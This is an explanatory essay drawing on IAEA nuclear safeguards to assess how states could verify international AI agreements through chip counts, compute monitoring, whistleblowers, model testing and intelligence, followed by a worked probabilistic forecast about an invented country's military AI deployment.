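Until 1991 the IAEA mainly checked nuclear material that states had declared. Inspectors visited the declared sites, measured the uranium and plutonium, and compared the results with the state's records. Iraq passed these checks. Inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad about twice a year and found its reactor fuel in order. Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium in other buildings there, which the inspectors did not visit. The IAEA learned the extent of this work only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

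A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Iraq's was largely correct but far from complete. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but they learn little from those visits about undeclared facilities, the sites that a state has not reported to inspectors or made public.

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to help with this. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its research on nuclear fuel and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter a place at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles left by earlier work. These rights would have allowed inspectors at Tuwaitha to enter the buildings next to the reactor.

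In the 2000s the IAEA also began to plan its inspections for each state as a whole, which it calls the state-level approach. Analysts work out how a particular state could get material for a bomb, then direct inspections to the steps involved. A state with reactors but no declared plant for extracting plutonium would get extra checks for signs of a hidden plant. Russia and some other governments objected that this gave the agency too much discretion and might make it depend on intelligence from their rivals.

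*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three kinds of information the IAEA uses to judge each state about once a year: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, trade data and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three, so a state hiding a plant has to keep its reports, its sites and its suppliers' records consistent. This seems to work reasonably well, since Bollfrass found that safeguards make intelligence estimates more accurate.

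Proposals for inspecting AI so far look more like the IAEA's inspections before 1991. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that they focus on preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already know about. They give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

### Four things to measure

The proposals measure chips, the work chips do, the models that come out, and what people know.

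| Measured | Ready or nearly ready | Needs research or new institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Counting visits, cameras, sales records | Chips that prove their own location |
| Work the chips do | Power meters, cloud companies' billing data | Tamper-resistant meters, network taps, trusted data centers for repeating a job |
| Models produced | Tests that a developer agrees to | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |
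| What people know | Whistleblower programs, interviews | Protection for staff against a hostile government |

Counting chips is the simplest method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judge that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. In a more advanced method, each chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and inspectors would use the delay in its replies to calculate the farthest it could be from each server. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

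Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

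Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose one job in 100 is a forbidden training run and the software classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly. Among 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 forbidden runs and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. The software could help inspectors choose which jobs to examine, but an alarm would not prove a violation.

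A cruder approach is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but training one large model across many groups would be very inefficient. If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, they can still check that it is switched off.

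### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines methods like these into six layers. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Once fully developed, each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own.

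The benefit of having six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all were independent, a violator's chance of escaping all six would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But a small, loyal team could defeat the whistleblower program, the interviews and the spies at once. If the three human layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three technical ones, the chance of escape would be 0.5², or 25%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" but acknowledge that it is unclear how effective the three human ones are. They also expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

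Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states can't verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari cites an estimate that developing meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take four more, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a separate secure processor to existing chips. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. This retrofit looks more promising because it doesn't require replacing the world's chips first, though nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a determined state.

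### How quickly a legal cluster could break the rules

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a state has declared a cluster of 100,000 H100s that serves ordinary customers. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of that goes into useful calculation. The time needed is:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that IAEA guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month. Inspectors who visited an AI cluster monthly could leave the day before a training run started and return to find the model finished. They would have had nothing to report from the earlier visit if the cluster was legal, declared and busy with civilian work at the time.

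The whole program would take at least 145 days, since the final run is at most a fifth of it. But much of the earlier work consists of smaller experiments that the agreement would allow and that look like commercial research, so the state could do them openly and break the rules only at the end. Inspectors could have even less warning than the 29 days the final run takes. If a developer declared a legal run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and let it continue past that total, it would reach the limit in about three more days.

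Better methods shorten the time further. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, a state could match the performance of today's 10²⁶-operation model with progressively less:

| Years from now | Days with 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 12,500 |
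| 3 | 1.3 | 4,400 |

Ho and colleagues' range gives 5 to 16 days after one year. At the central rate, the required cluster falls below 10,000 H100s in a little over two years, and outsiders already struggle to find sites smaller than that. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would also miss the later runs, which would use fewer. The agreement would have to lower its limit regularly, which would bring many more companies under inspection.

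Instead of relying on visits, inspectors could have the operator record every job on the cluster, then check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, and 100,000 chips supply 876 million in a year, so the records would have to account for more than 92% of the year's chip-hours. After a year of progress at the central rate, they would have to account for more than 97%.

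No such checks exist yet. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold this cluster would cross in under three days. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to check them.

### What a chip count misses

Inspectors who counted every chip correctly would still not know how many copies of a finished model existed or where they were, because the model is a file. Meituan's LongCat model has 1.6 trillion parameters and, at one byte per parameter, would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the data center so well that no one can take the weights out, then monitoring it closely, but that would not help with models whose developers have already published the weights.

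A state can also repurpose a legal model between visits, much as Iraq assigned its reactor fuel to a bomb in 1990 while inspectors still found all of it in place. Suppose an army wanted to train LongCat further on a billion tokens of military text. At six operations per token for each of its 48 billion active parameters, this would take about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 16 minutes on a thousand H100s running at 30% of their rated speed. Even if the job ran ten times slower, it would finish in under three hours.

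Inspectors would have most trouble with military use. Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

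Weapons score badly partly because they move around and partly because armies don't want rivals examining the software in their drones. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), left the detection of unauthorized deployment to future research. So the proposals are most developed for large training runs and least developed for military deployment, which many national estimates try to predict.

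### Asking people and testing models

Insiders can reveal things that chips can't, including who ordered a project and what it is for. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know the secret. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If each of 20 people on a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. The chance is the same with 200 people if fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. A government can keep the team small and watch it, so a whistleblower program works best against large projects in fairly open countries.

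Governments object that whistleblowing looks like spying. When the United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, Iran complained to the IAEA and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential. Whistleblowers also risk severe punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear program to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, private reporting channels. These would keep unrelated secrets safe and make it easier for a government to agree, but they would not protect an employee whose own government was violating the agreement.

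Interviews let inspectors compare accounts. Engineers who supposedly worked on a shopping service should be able to describe it consistently, and their answers should match the cluster's records. A state may insist on having an official in the room, which makes the answers much less useful. It may also refuse to name its engineers, either to hide something or to protect them. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in its June 2025 attacks, and a list of key staff could be used to choose targets. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing people at random from coded staff lists and keeping no names, but this would make it harder to follow up.

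Testing a model gives more direct evidence of its capability. Inspectors would have to know that they were testing the right model and that its developer had not trained it to do badly on purpose. Developers would fear that the testers would steal the weights, and armies would not want a rival to learn what their systems can't do. Some chips can run a test in a protected area that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps the model hidden from the testers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect such a test from a well-funded state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make these checks credible without exposing secrets, but most of the tools still need development.

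States could also promise to give notice before they deploy certain systems. Under the Vienna Document, European countries and the United States similarly announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead. An army would object that notice gives away its plans, and no state would announce a secret cyber weapon. If no notices came, inspectors also couldn't tell whether states had deployed nothing or had deployed systems secretly. The promise would help if someone later found an unannounced system in use. The government would then have broken a specific promise, whereas otherwise it could have called the system routine modernization.

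### When inspectors lose access

All of this depends on the state continuing to cooperate. From 1994, IAEA inspectors monitored a frozen reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea and about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly half a dozen bombs. In December 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and cut off promised fuel oil, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal but had to leave again in April 2009. When American scientists saw a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon in 2010, their hosts told them that construction had begun in April 2009.

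Iran reduced inspectors' access in stages. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it barred inspectors from the damaged ones. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, and the agency has not been able to verify what happened to it.

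Inspectors have no way to check Iran's declaration of one enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA on June 12, 2025 about the new plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

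The two sides disagree about who is responsible. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason prevented the inspectors' return. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening more attacks. The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's envoy said blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect. The bombing stopped the Isfahan visit and made later ones more dangerous, but it doesn't explain why Iran has given no account of its uranium.

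The interim memorandum that Washington and Tehran signed in June 2026 did not solve this. The IAEA's head said afterward that inspections would follow, but Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reports that an Iranian diplomat ruled out visits to the bombed sites before a final agreement and an end to all sanctions. By November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), members of Iran's parliament were discussing whether to leave the Nonproliferation Treaty, as North Korea had.

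Baker and colleagues note that under the nuclear rules, inspectors can presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide. But analysts should treat an unexplained refusal in a quiet year as much stronger evidence than one during a war, when an innocent state may refuse because it fears an attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state with a secret project would refuse inspectors 90% of the time, while an innocent state would refuse 5% of the time in peacetime and 60% of the time when it feared an attack. The likelihood ratio for a refusal would then be 18 in peacetime but only 1.5 when the state feared an attack.

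### Keeping some information flowing

After AI inspectors leave, their count of chips would stay roughly right for months, especially if sellers kept reporting new deliveries, but their knowledge of how the chips were being used could be wrong within a month. A well-designed agreement would therefore protect information about use as well as numbers, and keep some of it outside the state's control.

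Information that can be collected without a state's consent is the easiest to protect. The IAEA runs a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts tag and check the entries. Krawec recommends a public version for AI and rates it the most feasible of three IAEA tools examined in detail for use with AI, because independent researchers could build it without waiting for a treaty. It would keep running even if a state expelled inspectors, but it would miss whatever the state kept secret.

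Records of how chips were used are harder to protect. When Iran reduced access in 2021, it agreed to store the recordings from some IAEA cameras and hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. Iran never handed them over. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Under an AI agreement, the operator could keep the full records and deposit a short mathematical fingerprint of each day's traffic, which wouldn't reveal the data, with a neutral country. If inspectors later regained access, they could recalculate the fingerprints to check whether anyone had altered the records. A state could still destroy the records, and the method doesn't cover undeclared chips.

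Separate agreements also help, because a government that leaves one may stay in another. Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear arms in February 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges. But it said it would still give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. An AI agreement could put its chip registry, incident hotline and deployment notices in separate documents, so that a dispute over inspections would not end them all.

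Governments may be reluctant to declare all their data centers for fear of attack, since a full list would be very useful to an enemy air force. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through a war and several crises. Nobody verifies the lists, so they are weak evidence that either country has declared everything. But governments might declare more of their data centers if the same agreement prohibited attacks on them.

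If access breaks down, inspectors could return in steps. In November 2026 the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". For AI, a state might first allow power readings from its largest clusters, then a recount of their chips, and later interviews and model tests. The recount would be more useful if inspectors had recorded the chips' serial numbers on their first visit, because they could then tell which chips were missing and which were replacements.

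## Putting the estimate together: a worked example

Varland is an invented country, and every number about it here is invented too, chosen only to show the method. Its army tries out commercial AI tools and says it wants a planning system of its own. On January 1, 2027, a foreign ministry asks an analyst whether the army will deploy one within five years. The analyst first turns this into a question that somebody can check:

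*On December 31, 2031, will at least one Varland army corps regularly use an AI system that drafts operational plans and runs on a model trained in Varland with at least 10²⁶ operations?*

The question excludes downloaded models because the ministry worries most about a system whose weaknesses outsiders can't study in advance. Excluding them also makes the chip count relevant, since almost any country has enough hardware to run a downloaded model.

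### Step 1: Are there enough chips?

At 30% of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second, a final training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million) ≈ 39,000 H100e

The analyst rounds this up to 40,000. Since the final run uses a fifth or less of a program's compute, the whole program would occupy the same chips for at least 500 days. A project that started on July 1, 2029 would finish training in mid-November 2030, which leaves about 13 months to test the system and teach officers to use it. The analyst treats July 2029 as the latest workable start.

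The analyst's 90% range for Varland's compute in mid-2029 is 60,000 to 600,000 H100e, with a median of 190,000. The top of the range is about three times the median and the bottom is about a third of it. Published estimates often have this shape. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China is similarly lopsided. The analyst therefore assumes that the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve. A 90% range covers 3.29 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is:

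ln(600,000 ÷ 60,000) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.70

Under present policy the army could get at most half of the country's chips by contract, so Varland needs 80,000 in total for the army to get 40,000. The median estimate of 190,000 is ln(190,000 ÷ 80,000) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.24 standard deviations above 80,000, which gives an 89% chance that the chips suffice. If the government took every chip, a total of 40,000 would be enough, and the chance would be 99%.

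### Step 2: What might the government do?

The analyst considers three situations. Present policy may continue, a frightened government may order a crash program, or a new one may abandon the plan. Suppose the chance of a break with present policy is 10% a year. The chance of at least one break in five years is then:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

People often get this step wrong. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts. Adding the yearly risks would give 50% here, and averaging them would give 10%. Their forecasters did better than either shortcut, but most who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised that estimate too little for longer periods.

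The formula assumes the same risk every year, which may be false. If Varland holds an election in the autumn of 2029, the yearly risks might be 5%, 5%, 25%, 5% and 5%. The five-year total is almost unchanged at 39%, but most of the risk would then come after July 2029, too late for a crash program to finish.

If the risk is spread evenly over time, about 57% of breaks would come before July 2029. The analyst guesses that 40% of breaks would lead to a crash program and 60% to abandonment. This gives probabilities of 59% for present policy, 16% for a crash program and 25% for abandonment.

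A forecasting workshop has divided up a real question in much the same way. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports how six professional forecasters and five policy experts judged whether a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. Their average answer was 34%, made up of:

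| Form of government project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalized midway | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

The organizers counted a project as "government-led" only if the government controlled when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. They gave participants data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 23% of the AI developments and 78% of the megaprojects. An analyst who starts from past cases should therefore say which ones, because the choice can more than triple the starting probability.

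### Step 3: Multiply, then add

For each situation *s*, the analyst multiplies the chance of that situation by three conditional chances, then adds up the results:

P(deployed) = Σ P(s) × P(chips suffice | s) × P(built | chips suffice, s) × P(deployed | built, s)

Under present policy, the chance that the army builds the model depends on whether a funded project already exists. The analyst gives this a 10% probability. An existing project has an 80% chance of producing the model. If there is none, the chance that one starts in time and succeeds is 10%. Together these give:

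0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

A crash program that starts in time also has an 80% chance of success, but only 57% would start in time, so the overall chance of success is 45%. The analyst keeps the same latest start because the government, even with more chips than it needed, would still have to recruit staff and run experiments that depend on one another.

| Situation (all values invented) | Probability | Chips suffice | Built | Deployed | Product |
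|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy continues | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.062 |
| Crash program | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.057 |
| Program abandoned | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.12 |

The estimate is 12%. Almost half of it comes from the crash program, which has only a 16% chance of happening. An analyst who considered only the most probable situation would have missed that part.

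Averaging each column across the three situations first and then multiplying the averages gives only 9%, which is too low because the chances rise together. A government that orders a crash program is more likely both to build the system and to use it.

### Step 4: Update on evidence

Now suppose several researchers at Varland's military university, who had published steadily on planning software, stop publishing, and colleagues say they have moved to a closed institute. The analyst judges that this would happen 30% of the time if a funded project existed and 5% of the time if one didn't. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 5 = 6.

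Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by six gives 6 to 9, and 6 ÷ (6 + 9) is 40%. The chance that the army builds the model under present policy rises from 0.17 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, and the overall estimate rises from 12% to 20%. The 20% is probably a little low, because the calculation leaves out the head start that an existing project would also give a crash program.

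A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the estimate from 40% to 80%. But if the second report comes from the same colleagues as the first, it may add almost nothing.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. The same sign would raise a starting probability of 2% to only 11%, but one of 30% to 72%. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, recommends comparing each item of evidence with every hypothesis in a table and deleting items that don't help to separate the hypotheses. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note a possible objection that this method gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

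The ratio is also a judgment. With a ratio of three, the 40% would have been 25% and the overall estimate 16%; with a ratio of twelve, they would have been 57% and 24%. The CIA has found that such judgments can be hard. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three studies that used the method and reports that the results for the Middle East, the most complex case, were "less satisfying, and less impressive" than the others.

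#### When chips are evidence of a program

Suppose a new count shows that Varland has more than 90,000 H100e. The analyst would expect this 90% of the time if a project existed and 85% of the time if it didn't, because Varland's companies buy chips for their own customers. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06, so the probability of a project rises from 10% to 10.5%. Capacity is weak evidence of intent whenever a country would probably have it anyway. Under the guide's rule, the analyst would delete the count from a table about intent but keep it in the "chips suffice" column.

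A count *below* 90,000 would also change the probability little, lowering it from 10% to about 7%, since a project needs only 40,000.

Missing capacity is strong evidence against a program if the program would need that capacity and the search would have found it. Suppose a thorough check of sales, rentals and sites in a smaller country finds fewer than 10,000 H100e. If that result would occur 1% of the time with a program and 20% of the time without one, it lowers the probability of a program from 10% to about 0.6%.

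The 1% is hard to justify when a government is hiding its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's AI chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is about 25 times what this project needs. They think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, though they don't rule it out.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI compute China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before an international agreement. A comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes the estimate as between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total, with 80% confidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025. According to the post, team members had different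 intuitions about this, and the uncertainty is still substantial.

Hiding a cluster should also become easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. A cluster of 40,000 H100e needs about 40 megawatts today. In three years, a cluster with the same computing power would need about 10 (40 ÷ 1.6³), a level that some 500 data centers already exceed. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for buildings. If a search has a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists from 10% to about 5%.

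### Step 5: Find out which facts matter

The estimate is now 20%, and the analyst can afford one more investigation, into either chips or politics. To compare the two, the analyst assumes each investigation would fully answer its question, recalculates the estimate for every possible finding, and averages the sizes of the changes, weighting each by how likely the finding is.

A neighboring country, Estmark, provides a contrast. It is also invented. It has a tenth of Varland's chips, with a 90% range of 6,000 to 60,000 H100e, and its president has already ordered a crash program that the analyst thinks has a 90% chance of continuing. The chance that Estmark has the 40,000 H100e it needs is 14%. If the other chances are the same as for a Varland crash program that starts in time, the estimate for Estmark is:

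0.9 × 0.14 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 8%

| Investigation | Possible finding and its probability | New estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varland's chips | Half are enough for the army (89%) | 22% | 3 points |
| | Enough only if the government takes them all (10%) | 6% | |
| | Too few (1%) | 0% | |
| Varland's politics | A funded project exists (40%) | 35% | 12 points |
| | No funded project exists (60%) | 9% | |
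| Estmark's chips | Enough (14%) | 58% | 14 points |
| | Too few (86%) | 0% | |
| Estmark's politics | The program will continue (90%) | 9% | 2 points |
| | The president will drop it (10%) | Near 0% | |

In Varland, better political evidence would change the estimate about four times as much as a perfect chip count. In Estmark, a perfect chip count would change the estimate about nine times as much as better political evidence, because the analyst already knows what the president wants but not whether the country has the means. The ministry should send its chip specialists to Estmark and its political specialists to Varland.

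The analyst should vary the other inputs too. Halving the yearly risk of a political break to 5% gives an estimate of 21% for Varland, and doubling it to 20% gives 19%. The estimate hardly changes because some breaks lead to a crash program and others to abandonment, and these effects nearly cancel out. The direction of a break matters more. If four in five breaks led to a crash program, the estimate would be 26%, and if one in five did, it would be 17%. Predicting whether Varland's government will fall is therefore of little use without also considering who would replace it.

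### Step 6: Write it down and score it

The analyst reports three judgments, each in its own sentence:

- **Could:** If the army gets half of Varland's chips from July 2029, there is an 89% chance that they will be enough to train the model by mid-November 2030.
- **Is likely to:** There is a 20% chance that the army will have the system in regular use on December 31, 2031.
- **Is doing:** There is a 40% chance that a funded project to train the model exists today.

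The second sentence describes an unlikely event, and the report should say so.

The report also lists events that would require a new estimate. If the government orders a crash program before July 2029, the estimate should rise to about 63% (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the army cancels its plan, it should fall almost to zero. A new export rule that might leave Varland with fewer than 80,000 H100e would require recalculating the first column. The analyst has to revise the estimate on July 1, 2029 even if nothing has happened, because by then it is too late to start. If present policy is still in force and the probability of an existing project is still 40%, the estimate falls to about 15%.

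At the end of 2031 the analyst can calculate a Brier score, counting the outcome as 1 if the army has deployed the system and 0 if it hasn't:

| Forecast | Score if deployed | Score if not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One score is weak evidence of the analyst's skill, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The analyst should therefore average the scores of dozens of forecasts. Smaller forecasts, such as a 90% chance that policy will not change during 2027, help build that record sooner. The analyst may never be able to score the "could" and "is doing" sentences.

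### Do the numbers give false precision?

Many intelligence officers would object to this exercise. The 10% yearly chance of a break is a guess, and multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction, when the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way. The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided precise numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend."

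Words have costs of their own. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, retell this story and then test whether the extra detail in numbers is worth anything. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world events between 2011 and 2015, and rounded each one to the middle of the range that a verbal expression covers. If the detail were only noise, rounding would have done no harm. Instead, it made the average Brier score worse:

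| Rounded to | All forecasters | Best 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories ("we judge" or not) | 31% worse | 562% worse |
| Three confidence levels | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% worse | 40% worse |
| Seven phrases in current US guidelines | 0.7% worse | 6% worse |

The percentages for the best forecasters look very large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so even a small increase was proportionally large. For everyone else, using seven well-defined phrases lost very little accuracy. The study is therefore strong evidence against reports that say only "we judge" or "with moderate confidence", but it gives an ordinary analyst little reason to argue over 20% versus 22%. The forecasters also looked an average of only 76 days ahead, so the study can't show whether fine distinctions still help over five years.

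Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real". She worried mainly that vague scales lose the most information when the most accurate forecasters use them.

Overconfidence is a more serious problem than extra digits. Friedman asked nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to judge whether statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90%, they were right about 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

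These were quick answers to a survey, and a finished estimate should be better. In an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts, Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident rather than overconfident. Varland's analyst should therefore check for overconfidence, but not automatically move every probability toward 50%. Reading about earlier participants' mistakes for two minutes improved the officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274, but that is still worse than they would have scored by always saying 50%.

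Friedman also found a bias toward saying yes. He asked some officials how likely it was that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. The ministry could run the same check by asking one group of analysts how likely Varland is to deploy the system by the end of 2031, and another how likely it is to still lack the system then.

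The rest of the objection is about presentation. "19.7%" would be too precise, and "20%" alone would hide how much the estimate depends on one judgment about a project nobody has seen. The analyst can write "about 20%, but 35% if a funded project exists and 9% if it doesn't." An official who disagrees can then dispute the 40% chance of a project, or the 80% chance that it would succeed, and see how much the estimate changes, which wouldn't be possible if the analyst had written only "a fair chance."
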